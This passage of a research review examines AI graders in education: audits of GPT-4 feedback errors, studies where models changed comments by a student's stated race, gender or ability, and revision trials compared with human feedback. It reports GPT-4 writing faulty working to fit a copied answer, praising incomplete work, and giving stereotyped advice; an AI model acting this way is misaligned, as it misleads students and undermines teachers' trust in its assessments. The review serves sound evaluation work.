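This is wrong because the left-hand side equals 878.64. The correct prediction is 945.36, which uses 1 for the children instead of 2. GPT-4 had probably copied the result from the model answer and written faulty working to go with it. Its explanations could evidently be wrong even when it had the correct answer. In 14 comments on another exercise, it showed the correct shortcut formula for the chi-squared statistic and then explained a different method.

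The audit also found that GPT-4 flagged errors where there were none. Ten students correctly wrote that each extra euro of income goes with 0.3021 euros more spending on holidays, but GPT-4 marked them wrong because the model answer was "30 cents". In an exercise about ownership of cats and dogs, it made up birds and fish.

Herklotz and colleagues worry less about these mistakes, which most students would notice, than about wrong explanations that sound right. For instance, six of GPT-4's comments implied that Spearman's correlation works only for continuous measurements, a claim a beginner has little reason to doubt. In fact, it also works for data that can only be ranked.

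Errors that cluster in this way are fairly easy to find. If the instructor had read five random comments on each exercise, 190 in total, they would have had an over 90% chance of seeing the fault in each of the two worst exercises. This check would usually miss an error that appears in one comment out of 70.

Herklotz and colleagues also coded 276 comments on four of the exercises by type of feedback. About two-thirds contained praise, including "Good work" for an incomplete answer. Comments on the same mistake also varied by chance. Of several students who left the mode out of a list of averages, one was told only that it was missing and that there could be several correct options, while another also got an explanation of what the mean, median and mode are for.

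### Other error counts

Earlier audits found many more errors. Balse and colleagues (2023), whose work Chen and colleagues summarise, had GPT-3.5-turbo explain the mistakes in 30 faulty Python programs. Of the 30 explanations, 28 named at least one real mistake, but 15 contained a false statement and 10 left out a mistake. Only 10 were correct and complete. Even so, when TAs ranked these explanations together with ones written by TAs, without knowing who had written each, GPT-3.5's had an average rank of 2.48, nearly level with the best TA's 2.45.

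Jia, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*, examined feedback on 50 project reports from a postgraduate programming course. Two people checked each sentence of the feedback for hallucinations, or content the model had made up. Chen and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 23.5% for GPT-4 and 27.1% for an older model that the researchers had trained on past instructors' feedback.

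The 23.5% rate can't be compared directly with the 7% from Munich, because it is a share of sentences and the Munich figure is a share of whole comments. If 23.5% of sentences contained invented content and these errors were spread randomly, about three-quarters of five-sentence comments would contain at least one. The tasks also differed, since a project report has no model answer and GPT-4 therefore had much less information to work from.

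Graders also vary in whether they mostly miss real errors or report false ones. In another study summarised by Chen and colleagues, Estévez-Ayres and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on 52 student programs that run several processes at once. The models found nearly all the real faults of the three kinds the researchers looked for, but at best only 44% of the faults they reported were real. A student who trusts such a grader may spend time trying to fix code that already works.

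All of these counts come from models released in 2023 or earlier. Later models are far better at mathematics and programming, so they probably make fewer of these errors, but none of these studies measures how many fewer. *WIP* (2025) describes a homework tutor for electrical circuits that used GPT-4o, a slightly more recent model. Of 66 student responses, 60 called the tutor's feedback useful and one reported errors. Another student wrote that the tutor had marked an answer wrong even though it matched the one the tutor gave as correct. This is much weaker evidence than the counts, because complaints miss the errors that students didn't notice.

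### Comments that would fit any essay

An error count can miss a generic comment, because the comment may contain no false statement. One simple check is to give a reader the comment and four essays on the same question, and ask which essay it was written for. The reader should nearly always be right if the comments are specific, and right about one time in four if they are fully generic.

Software can do something similar with thousands of comments. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists *a* and *b* is

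distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

To test whether a grader's comments are generic, a researcher can convert each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure the cosine distance between lists. This distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The grader comments twice on each essay, and the researcher compares the average distance between comments on the same essay with the average distance between comments on different essays. If the grader responds to what the student wrote, comments on the same essay should be much closer together. If the two averages are nearly equal, the comments are generic. All the essays should answer the same question, because otherwise a grader could look specific by inserting the topic into a stock paragraph.

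*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) includes a check that comes close to measuring genericness, though the study was not designed to do so. Six models each commented twice on the same 300 school essays. For GPT-5 mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, the average distance between the two comments on an essay was 0.1610. For random pairs of comments, most of which should have come from different essays, it was 0.1612. The two averages differed by no more than 0.0003 for any of the six models.

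Taken literally, this means that two comments on the same essay were no more alike than comments on two different students' essays. This is hard to believe, since the essays covered subjects as different as driverless cars and the exploration of Venus, and comments would normally mention the subject. The calculation may not have paired the comments as the paper describes. The result is a good reason to run the test properly, with essays on a single question, but it isn't reliable enough to show that AI comments are generic.

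### Changing only the description of the student

A counterfactual audit tests a grader for bias by submitting the same essay several times and changing only what the prompt says about the student. A consistent difference in the comments must then come from the description. Comparing the comments that different groups of students receive on their own essays can't show whether the grader is biased, because the essays differ too. Models rarely write the same comment twice, so the audit needs many essays to separate the effect of the description from ordinary variation between comments.

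In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth graders, who are about 13 or 14. Half the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. Two of the models were from Meta (Llama-3.1 8B and the larger Llama-3.3 70B) and two were from OpenAI (GPT-3.5-turbo and the newer GPT-4o). The basic prompt asked for comments that would best address the student's needs. Other versions added one sentence, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino."

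The researchers looked for words that became more common with each description of the students. They compared the odds of each word in the two sets of comments and divided the natural logarithm of the ratio by its standard error to get a *z* score. For example, if "polished" appears 60 times in 100,000 words when the prompt calls the students Asian and 30 times when it calls them White, the ratio is 2, its logarithm is 0.69 and the standard error is about √(1/60 + 1/30) = 0.22, so *z* is 3.1. Tan and colleagues kept words with a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also smoothed the counts so that rare words did not produce extreme scores.

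For each description they listed the 20 most distinctive words. They then calculated what share of a comment's words came from the list, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic.

| Description added | Some of the distinctive words | Share with no description | Change with the description (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | spelling, vocabulary, mistake, English | 4.9% | +3.8 |
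| Learning disability | try, easier, shorter, simpler | 3.3% | +3.3 |
| Black | powerful, experience, stereotype, responsibility | 1.0% | +1.9 |
| Hispanic | family, cultural, English, formal | 1.7% | +2.0 |
| Asian | respect, academic, mindful, polished | 2.4% | +1.4 |
| Female | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | 6.1% | +0.6 |

When the prompt called the student an English language learner, the models wrote more about spelling and grammar and less about evidence and argument. When it mentioned a learning disability, they more often suggested shorter and simpler sentences. Some comments to students with a racial label were absurd. GPT-4o advised an "Asian" student to capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail". It suggested that a "Hispanic" student mention family responsibilities. Essays by "White" students got more comments on evidence and structure.

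Gender had a small effect on this measure, but GPT-3.5 suggested that a "female" student explain how community service can help "girls like us". "Male" students got more requests for evidence and reasoning.

Some adaptation is reasonable, since a student who is learning English may well want help with it. But the label led the models to spend more of the comment on spelling and less on the argument, even though the essay was the same each time and the models could see every spelling mistake without the label. Tan and colleagues compare this with research finding that human teachers tend to give minority students more praise and less criticism.

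The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. The researchers chose the 20 words because they were distinctive in these comments, then measured how common the words were in the same comments, so an increase was almost guaranteed. Picking the words from half of the essays and measuring their share in the other half would have been better. The word lists for race and gender also depended on the assignment. Only 24% to 38% of the top words were the same for both essay questions, compared with 63% to 72% for descriptions of students' learning needs or motivation.

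The study is also limited because it did not include the newest models at the time, such as ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as Sparks (2026) points out in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*. Tan and colleagues expect that better models alone won't solve the problem and cite evidence that models designed to be unbiased still make biased associations.

### Gender words inside the essay

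Du and colleagues tested six models, some of them newer, and looked only at gender. They ran two experiments on 600 argumentative school essays that contained gendered words. In the first, they changed the words in the essay, for example turning a boy who wants to be a cowboy into a girl who wants to be a cowgirl. In the second, they left the essay alone and changed the prompt, which named the writer as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school. They measured how much the comments differed, using the cosine distance described above, and compared the result with randomly shuffled pairs.

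| Model | Male words in the essay changed to female (*d*) | "John" compared with "Emily" (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Changing male words in an essay to female ones shifted the comments from all six models, while the reverse change had no clear effect on any of them. Du and colleagues take this as evidence of a bias deep in the models. But comments often repeat words from the essay, so even a fair grader's comments about a cowgirl and a cowboy will differ. Repetition can't easily explain why the effect ran in only one direction, although the puzzling results for shuffled pairs make any explanation uncertain. The shift was also small, at about 0.01, compared with about 0.16 between two comments on the same unchanged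 essay.

The John and Emily experiment is more convincing because the essay stayed the same. Three of the six models reacted. The newer GPT-5 mini reacted less than GPT-4o mini, which is hopeful, but this is only one comparison.

A distance shows only that the comments differ, not how, so the researchers also read samples. GPT-4o mini tended to offer John options ("You could have...") and give Emily instructions ("Avoid overly complex sentences"). The difference was small, with phrases that leave the choice to the student appearing at a rate of 28.0 per 100 words for John and 27.1 for Emily. These counts came from 50 samples chosen from clusters of comments where the groups differed.

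### Graders that never receive a description

An obvious reply to these studies is that many AI graders receive no information about the student. In Munich, for example, StudyLabs sent GPT-4 each answer without a description of the student. Teachers can also leave descriptions out. Sparks quotes Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own writing coach. She avoids describing individual students and instead gives the program her rubric and a specific goal, such as writing four or five sentences instead of one to three.

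Tan and colleagues tested part of this reply by replacing the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. The comments still changed in some cases, and Black names led to more of the words on the list for Black students. But the effects were smaller and less consistent than those of explicit descriptions. The writers' real characteristics, which the models could only guess from the essay, had even smaller effects, often about a tenth the size of those of explicit descriptions.

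The reply therefore works fairly well for a grader that sees only the essay and the rubric, especially if the software removes the student's name. It works less well for products that teachers connect to a school's records, which may include a student's language status, disabilities and past results. It also doesn't cover personalisation based on the student's earlier work, which is one of the main things vendors promise.

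Past achievement had one of the largest effects in the study. When the prompt included no description of the student, 10.6% of the counted words came from the 20 on the low-achievement list, including "should", "spelling" and "unclear". The share fell to about 6.4% for a student described as exceeding academic standards and rose to about 13.0% for one described as not meeting them. Shute recommended a similar difference, with explicit correction for weaker students and hints for stronger ones. But the two students had handed in the same essay, and only the one with the better record got advice on developing her argument.

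### What wrong feedback costs learners

An audit can't show how faulty comments affect students. A student may ignore one, notice the mistake or rewrite her answer to fit it, and if a human marker checks the comments first, she may never see it. A stereotyped comment might discourage her, or she might not notice it. To measure the harm, researchers have to give some learners faulty feedback on purpose and compare their results with those of other learners.

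Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a study in which Tiffany Li and her team built a chatbot for introductory statistics and planted factual errors in its answers. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, could check the answers in an online textbook or with a search engine, and could earn a small bonus by using a button to report problems. They still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in the group whose chatbot made none.

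Non-native English speakers and people who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors. Participants who trusted the chatbot less caught more errors. Women and people who knew less about the subject lost more marks when they encountered errors. If the students in the circuits course were no better at spotting errors than these participants, their two complaints could reflect about 13 errors.

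People could use the faulty chatbot during practice, so their practice scores don't show how much they learned. The paper on the experiment, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), reports that errors people failed to notice also harmed learning outcomes and confidence. But it describes the setting as quasi-experimental, which usually means the groups were not fully randomised. People also consulted the chatbot as they wished, whereas a grader comments on work they have already handed in.

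Solan (2026), in *Study*, describes a randomised trial by Da Teng and colleagues in which 111 medical students answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Students who saw no explanations got 21% right, those who saw correct AI explanations got 23%, and those who saw plausible but deliberately misleading AI explanations got 9%. Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by about the same amount. In the misleading group, 70% of wrong answers were the ones the explanation promoted.

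The students saw the explanations while answering, so this was not a test of learning either. The questions were also far too hard for them. Exam questions of this kind usually have four or five options, so a score of 21% is about what students would get by guessing, and students who are guessing are easy to mislead. The harm would probably be smaller on material that students partly understood.

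In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered trial, in which researchers commit to their plan in advance. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who worked through 12 maths problems. Three groups got feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of it, and the fourth got no feedback. All the learners answered the same questions before and after. As expected, the group with entirely correct feedback improved more than the group with no feedback, but so did the group whose feedback was always wrong.

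Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and had to work out the maths for themselves. They spent more time on the task and reported more confusion, and learners rated feedback with more errors as less accurate. The explanation fits earlier research in which students understood algebra better after finding and correcting mistakes in worked examples. It also fits Weijers and colleagues' trial, in which physics students were warned that GPT-4o could often be wrong and seemed to gain from their conversations with it whether or not it was right.

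The group with errors in half its feedback showed no clear advantage over the group that received no feedback. That may be because the errors were harder to spot among correct comments, or because groups of about 63 people are too small to detect a modest effect. The tests before and after used identical questions, so they don't measure transfer or long-term memory.

None of these experiments closely matches a real grader. In Munich, 93% of the comments had no errors, so students had little reason to suspect a wrong one. The learners who did well with entirely wrong feedback had much more chance to notice the errors. A rare, plausible error is more like the ones Li's participants saw, and they did not report most of those.

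Warning students that AI can make mistakes might make them more careful. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested such a warning with 252 seventh graders in Tokyo, who practised algebra with a cartoon tutor. Some pupils read that the tutor could make mistakes, while others read only that they should pay attention to its messages. The tutor made no mistakes, because its hints came from fixed rules. Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but they made about as many errors and took about as long. Because classes were cancelled, too few pupils took the final test to show whether those who saw the warning learned more.

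Li's team has also tried changing how the chatbot writes. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, people accepted fewer wrong answers from a version that always expressed uncertainty, but its effects on learning were mixed. Shorter replies helped people spot errors of logic, but people did not check other sources more often.

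## Experiments that measure the revised draft

In a revision experiment, students write a draft, one group gets AI comments, everyone revises, and a person or a program scores both drafts. The experiment can fit into a single lesson, and it measures students' writing rather than raters' opinions of the comments. How informative the result is depends mostly on what the comparison group received and who or what scored the drafts.

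### FeedbackWriter

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan between January and April 2025 with 354 students and 11 TAs. The students wrote two essays. In one, they assumed a growing preference for oat milk and analysed either a price floor for almond milk or a tax on the water farmers use. In the other, they found a market failure in the news and proposed a remedy. The rubrics had about 35 items per essay and gave credit for the economics, not the writing.

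The TAs wrote their comments in FeedbackWriter, a system built on GPT-4o that works through the rubric one item at a time. For each item, it prompts GPT-4o to list every sentence in which the student tries to address the item, then to give reasons followed by a verdict on whether those sentences satisfy it. The model then writes a comment, which is praise if the item is satisfied and otherwise a question that points to the gap without giving the answer. For instance, one item on the water tax required students to explain that consumers and producers both bear the burden. For a student who had discussed only consumers, the model's comment began, "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?"

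The TA sees the essay on one side of the screen, with the relevant sentences highlighted. On the other side, each rubric item has a box showing the model's verdict and two suggested comments, one from the model and one that instructors had used in earlier semesters. The final comment box starts empty, so the student receives only what the TA enters. The TA can insert either suggestion, edit it, or write something else. The TA can also reverse the verdict, which switches the model's suggestion between praise and criticism.

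The system needed more precise rubrics than the TAs, who knew from the course what "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" meant. The instructors rewrote the item to ask why deadweight loss (the value that a policy destroys rather than transfers between groups) exists and to require students to say that it is large. The TAs reversed nearly five verdicts per first draft on the first assignment and fewer than one on the second, which had clearer rubrics. Over the semester, they kept 89% of the verdicts. About half of their comments started from the model's suggestions and about a fifth from the older ones.

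The comparison group was demanding. Its TAs used a tool that looked the same and had the same rubrics and older comments, but no AI suggestions. All the TAs had earned an A or A+ in the course and had taken a semester of training in giving feedback. Lu and colleagues randomly assigned the TAs, along with their sections, to one version of the tool for the first essay and swapped the versions for the second, so every student received both kinds of feedback. Students also received a provisional score with the comments on their first draft, but it did not count.

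| | TAs with AI suggestions | TAs without |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, average score | 47% | 50% |
| Final draft, average score | 69% | 67% |
| Average gain (percentage points) | 23 | 17 |
| Average length of comments | 286 words | 157 words |
| Post-test, average score | 59% | 56% |

Lu and colleagues' main result is that AI-mediated feedback led to better final drafts, with *d* = 0.50. They compare this to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile, which looks too generous. The raw difference in gains was 6 points and individual gains had a standard deviation of 16, an effect of about 0.38. The final drafts differed by only 2 points, or about 0.12. These raw figures slightly understate the benefit, because more of the AI-mediated essays came from the first assignment, on which scores were lower. The paper's statistical model adjusts for the assignment, first draft, student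 and TA, and estimates a benefit of 5 points, or nearly two extra rubric items. Divided by the standard deviation of final drafts (17 points), that is about 0.29, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 61st percentile. The published 0.50 probably comes from dividing by the smaller standard deviation that remains after those adjustments.

The TAs spent about as long on each essay in both conditions, though they wrote nearly twice as much with the AI suggestions. Some said that they decided on each item themselves before looking at the model's verdict, and that they went back to the essay when they disagreed with the verdict. Lu and colleagues note that a university that mainly wants to save time might therefore prefer AI comments without a TA, but they did not test that option.

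### The post-test

The day after the final draft was due, students could take an extra-credit quiz on the economics covered in the essay. Someone who did not know which feedback each student had received marked the quizzes by hand, so the quiz scores are the only outcome that did not depend on a model's scoring.

Quiz scores showed no reliable difference between the conditions. Students with AI-mediated feedback averaged 59% and the others 56%, but the gap comes from the mix of quizzes. Scores on the second quiz were about 35 points lower than on the first, and the second quiz made up a larger share of the comparison group's results. After adjusting for this, the statistical model estimates that students with AI-mediated feedback scored 0.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from about 2 points lower to about 1 point higher.

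The model also adjusts for the quality of the final draft, which could have hidden some learning. If the comments taught students something by helping them revise, that adjustment would remove part of the effect. The published figures suggest that this has little effect on the result. Five extra points on the final draft went with about half a point more on the quiz, and adding that back still leaves a difference of roughly zero.

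Lu and colleagues suggest that a single revision gives students only one chance to practise each idea, and that more practice and a larger sample would be needed to detect learning gains. They may well be right, but the trial's results are also consistent with the extra comments having taught nothing.

The quiz was also optional. On the first assignment, 71% of the students with AI-mediated feedback took it, compared with 78% of the others. On the second, the figures were 84% and 91%. Lu and colleagues report no significant difference in participation, although it was lower with AI-mediated feedback both times. If mostly weaker students skipped the quiz, the averages would make AI-mediated feedback look slightly better than it was, so a hidden benefit would be less likely.

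### A model that scores its own advice

The weakest part of the trial is its scoring. GPT-4o assigned the draft scores in the table, judging each rubric item with the same procedure that had produced the suggestions.

Lu and colleagues give several reasons for using it. The TAs' scores on first drafts were provisional, and the TAs were inconsistent with one another even after repeated meetings to agree on standards. It was also impractical for one person to mark everything, since an expert needed more than 13 hours to mark a sample of 60 essays and would have needed about 300 hours for all 1,366. That is a lot of work, but not an unreasonable amount for the main outcome of a trial.

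A check against the expert's marks found that GPT-4o agreed on 84.6% of 2,100 judgements. The newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did only about one percentage point better, so the choice of model probably matters less than the method.

Lu and colleagues also respond to the concern about self-preference bias, which is strongest when a model judges its own text. Here the students wrote the essays, and the suggestions contained questions rather than answers, which left students little of the model's wording to copy. This is a fair response, but the scoring could still favour the AI-mediated group in another way.

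Suppose GPT-4o marks a rubric item as missing from a paragraph that satisfies it. In the AI-mediated condition, the TA may accept this and send the student a question. The student adds a sentence, GPT-4o now marks the item as satisfied, and the draft appears to have improved. In the comparison condition, the TA reads the same paragraph, sees nothing wrong and says nothing. GPT-4o marks the item as missing both times, so the draft shows no gain. GPT-4o's error has therefore made AI-mediated feedback look more effective than the comparison.

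Nobody knows how often this happened. The TAs prevented some cases by reversing 11% of the verdicts, but an accuracy of 84.6% still means about five wrong judgements in every 35, and the benefit is less than two items. If the mistakes were equally common in both conditions, they would add noise and probably make the benefit look smaller than it was. If they followed the pattern above, they could account for much of the benefit. The paper gives one accuracy figure for all 60 essays, which can't distinguish these cases. Comparing the scorer's accuracy in the two conditions would have been a useful first check, and having people who never saw the suggestions mark a few hundred final drafts would be better.

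The small number of sections is a lesser problem. Lu and colleagues calculated that they needed 350 students, but they randomised 11 sections, and students in one section share a TA. Swapping the conditions helps a great deal, because each TA is compared with herself. If TAs who had the AI suggestions first later imitated them, the difference between conditions would shrink. Several TAs said they wanted to imitate them, but they rarely managed it under time pressure. The statistical model allows some TAs to have better students than others, but assumes that the AI suggestions helped every TA equally. If they helped two or three TAs a lot and the rest very little, the true uncertainty would be larger than the paper reports.

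It is also unclear why the drafts improved. The AI-mediated comments covered more of the rubric, and GPT-4.1 rated a larger share as actionable (89% against 76%). Students whose TAs inserted more of the model's criticisms improved more, by about half a point per criticism. But the TAs chose how many to insert, so this association isn't experimental evidence. The suggestions may have worked because they led TAs to point out more of the missing items.

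### Trials against little or no feedback

In other trials, the comparison group revises without comments, which is an easier test for AI feedback. In one such trial, by Meyer and colleagues, comments from GPT-3.5-turbo improved revised essays by only 0.19 standard deviations.

*Enhancing university level English proficiency with generative AI* (Chan, Lo and Wong, 2024) reports a larger effect from the same model. First-year students at a university in Hong Kong had 30 minutes to argue for or against a ban on tablets and smartphones for children under five. A researcher sent some of the essays to GPT-3.5 and emailed those students up to 500 words of feedback. The others received only a request to improve their essays. Everyone then had five minutes to prepare and 20 minutes to revise, and two instructors marked each version. The students with feedback gained 7.59 marks and the others gained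 4.47, an effect size of *d* = 0.43.

This would be useful evidence, because people scored the essays and the paper reports a sample of 918 students, 342 with feedback and 576 without. But the statistics do not fit that sample. The test that compares the two gains has 192 degrees of freedom, which should equal the number of students minus two, so it covers only 194 students. The average gains also suggest two equal groups of 97, because 7.587629 marks is 736 divided by 97 and 4.474227 is 434 divided by 97, to six decimal places. Chan and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other 724 students.

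Lo, Wong and Chan also published *Generative AI and Essay Writing* (2024), which describes the same essay question and the same split of 342 and 576 students. The journal has since retracted that article, and its web page gives no reason. A third paper, *The impact of generative AI on essay revisions and student engagement*, describes the same experiment with 1,102 students over two semesters. This time the comparison group received general guidance written by a teacher, yet its reported gain is 4.474227, identical to six decimal places to the gain of the group that had no feedback. The third paper's own averages for the first and second drafts give a gain of 4.88.

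These may be only careless errors, but it would be unwise to rely on the effect of 0.43 or the number 918.

*The Impact of an NLP-Based Writing Tool on Student Writing* (Sairam, Burkhardt and Lottridge, 2025) reports the third trial in which the comparison group received no feedback. The trial tested Write-On with Cambi!, a product of the researchers' employer, Cambium Assessment. The tool highlights the parts of a student's argument, prompts the student about any that are missing, and flags spelling and grammar errors without correcting them. It is closer to older writing software than to an AI grader that writes free-form comments. At the end of the 2024 school year, 262 seventh graders in 11 American classrooms wrote an argumentative essay. About half of them, chosen at random, had access to the tool.

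Students with access to the tool scored higher on conventions, elaboration and organisation, with effect sizes of 0.25 to 0.26. The researchers call this a large effect by the standards of school interventions, but it was only just statistically significant, and a second test, better suited to scores on a short scale, narrowly missed the usual threshold. Group sizes also differ between the paper's text (138 with the tool and 124 without) and its results table (115 and 133).

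Cambium's own scoring program, Autoscore, marked the essays. The tool prompts students to include elements that tend to go with higher scores, so its prompts overlap with what Autoscore rewards. Sairam and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a smaller effect on tests that are less closely matched to the tool or that come later. They add that students without the tool knew they were missing out on something new and may have tried less hard. On two of the three scales, a score of 0 meant that the student had not really attempted the essay. Fewer students with the tool scored 0 on these scales, so part of the benefit may be that more students made a real attempt.

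The effect also varied a lot between classrooms. On organisation, students with the tool did better in six classrooms, worse in four, and the same in one. In the largest class (70 students), the teacher went through each part of the feedback with the students, and the effect was 0.22. In another large class, whose teacher thought students might be unmotivated after their end-of-year tests, it was −0.03. Most classes had so few students that many of these differences could be due to chance.

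The most informative data from this pilot are the copies of each essay that the software saved every two minutes, which show whether students were adding text at the end or changing what they had already written. Students with the tool made more changes of over three words within the existing text. Among students who scored 3 for organisation, the highest score anyone reached, those with the tool averaged nearly 11 such changes and those without it just over two. The tool seems to have made students go back over their work, which many would not otherwise have done.

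### Trials against human comments

AI comments look less impressive when the comparison group gets comments from a person. *Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education* (Grion, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 238 trainee primary teachers at the University of Padua. In groups of four or five, the students designed a teaching project, received feedback and revised the project. The researchers randomly gave each of the 47 groups feedback from OpenAI's o4-mini, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 or two instructors working together. Both models could consult the lecture slides, the readings and a rubric that the students had helped to write. The students did not know where their feedback came from.

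| Source of feedback | Groups | Average before (out of 30) | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 15 | 23.80 | 27.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16 | 24.94 | 28.00 |
| Two instructors | 16 | 22.69 | 27.44 |

The same two instructors scored all the projects without knowing which feedback a group had received or whether they were reading a first or a revised version. This is much better than having a model score them, although the instructors might have recognised some projects that followed their advice.

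All three sets of groups improved, with no significant difference between them. Every group had feedback, so the trial can't show how much of the average gain of 3.9 points came from the feedback. The students also had a second attempt, more time and a rubric they knew well, and some would surely have improved without any comments.

Grion and colleagues also tested for equivalence, which means showing that any difference is too small to matter. This is a stronger claim than failing to find a difference. They decided in advance that a difference of less than one point out of 30 would not matter. By this standard, o4-mini was equivalent to the instructors. DeepSeek R1 was no worse than the instructors by the same standard, but its result was too uncertain to show equivalence.

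After revising, 91% of the groups scored 27 or more, so one kind of feedback had very little room to do better than another. Differences of up to one point count as no difference here, but the revised scores had a standard deviation of just 0.95, so one point is more than a whole standard deviation. In most education research that would be a very large effect. Grion and colleagues acknowledge the ceiling and rely more on scores adjusted for the first version, but these are still calculated from the same crowded final scores. The raw gains are less restricted but far less precise. When the instructors' groups are compared with the o4-mini groups, the margin of error runs from 4.5 points in one direction to 5 in the other.

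Three smaller comparisons also do not show an advantage for AI comments. *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026) describes an experiment in which 70 graduate students wrote an argumentative essay and revised it after feedback from a teacher or from one of two AI prompts. One prompt only asked for feedback, while the other told the model to reason step by step first. By the study's rubric, the step-by-step prompt produced better comments than the teacher or the other prompt, but the students who received them did not improve their essays significantly more.

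The title overstates this result, since the teacher's comments led to comparable gains, not larger ones. With about 23 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.8 or more, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for either side. This is still another case where better-rated comments did not lead to clearly better work.

In *Teacher, Peer, or AI?*, Weidlich and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 90 students to feedback from a teacher, a fellow student or a language model, and hid the source from them. The students found the teacher's feedback less fair and harder to accept, and were less willing to revise in response to it, but it produced the largest improvements in scientific argument and formal quality. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same mismatch between what students like and what helps them in feedback on learning goals.

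In *Peer Review or AI Feedback in EFL Writing Instruction*, eighty university students learning English revised their essays after comments from either classmates or ChatGPT-5. Those with comments from classmates improved more in coherence and vocabulary. One small comparison can't show that classmates give better feedback than recent models in general, but it is evidence against the idea that AI feedback fell short in other studies only because they tested older models.

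### How the trials compare

The table leaves out the three comparisons with fewer than 100 students.

| Trial | Feedback | Comparison group | Who scored the drafts | Effect on the revised work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | TAs with suggestions from GPT-4o | TAs without suggestions | GPT-4o, same procedure | 0.50 as published, about 0.29 by the ordinary spread |
| Meyer and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Instruction to revise | Separate program trained on expert ratings | 0.19 |
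| Chan and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Instruction to revise | Two instructors | 0.43, with serious doubts about the data |
| Sairam and colleagues | Write-On with Cambi! | No tool | The company's own program | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| Grion and colleagues | o4-mini or DeepSeek R1 | Comments from two instructors | The same instructors, blinded | No significant difference |

AI feedback has a small positive effect compared with no feedback or only an instruction to revise. AI comments on their own do about as well as human comments or somewhat worse. Students with AI-assisted feedback did better than students with human comments only in the Michigan experiment, where the AI was helping trained TAs. The effect sizes cannot be ranked because the comparison groups differ, so an effect of 0.29 over a trained TA's comments is more impressive than one of 0.25 over no feedback.

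Every positive result in the table except the Hong Kong trial's comes from scores given by a program. Automatic scoring is not necessarily biased. In Meyer and colleagues' trial, the scoring program was independent of the model that wrote the comments, and the effect was the smallest of the four. Scores are more doubtful when they come from the same model, or the same company, as the feedback. The instructors in Padua were independent of the two models they were judging, but almost every project in their trial ended up near the top of the scale.

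### Following instructions

Even when the scoring is perfectly accurate, a higher score on the revised draft doesn't show what the student has learned. In the water tax example, the comment asks who bears the burden, and a student who had written only about consumers adds, "Farmers and their customers both bear part of the tax." That sentence satisfies the rubric item and raises the score.

If the student concludes that both sides always share a tax, she will get the earlier question about the landlords wrong. Her revised essay did not show this mistake, because the rubric covered only whether she said that both sides share this particular tax.

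A student can gain marks on a revised draft by adding each item the feedback says is missing, without understanding how the items fit together. This can happen with any feedback, including a good teacher's, but it is a particular risk with AI graders that work from a detailed rubric, because the comments on the first draft and the score on the second are based on the same list. FeedbackWriter makes this harder by asking questions instead of supplying the missing sentence, but the student could still find the answer in her notes or get it from a chatbot.

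Feedback can improve a draft without a student doing the revising. In *FeedEval* (2026), small language models revised school essays by following feedback, and another model scored the results. Feedback that the researchers' system selected as high quality led to larger gains than feedback it rejected, except on organisation, where the improvement was marginal. This is a sensible way to compare comments cheaply, but the models' parameters did not change as they revised, so the essays improved without any learning.

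Some of the students whom Lo and colleagues interviewed in Hong Kong described the difference. One said of the AI's feedback, "it's only making corrections, it's not really teaching me anything." Another said that he now checked his own work under the headings the feedback had used. If he does this with his next essay, he has learned something that his score on the essay about tablets can't show.

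Measuring revision is still useful, because a student who can't improve an essay with the comments in front of her is unlikely to write a better one a month later without them. Revision also shows whether students act on feedback, and often they don't. In *Feedback from generative AI*, which analysed 14,236 school students' work on ordinary classroom tasks, about half the students changed nothing after receiving AI feedback. In Michigan, students with better final drafts scored higher on the quiz, even after allowing for their first drafts. But a 10-point difference in the final draft went with less than one point on the quiz, and some of that may be because some students knew more economics or worked harder.

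## Experiments that measure later work done without help

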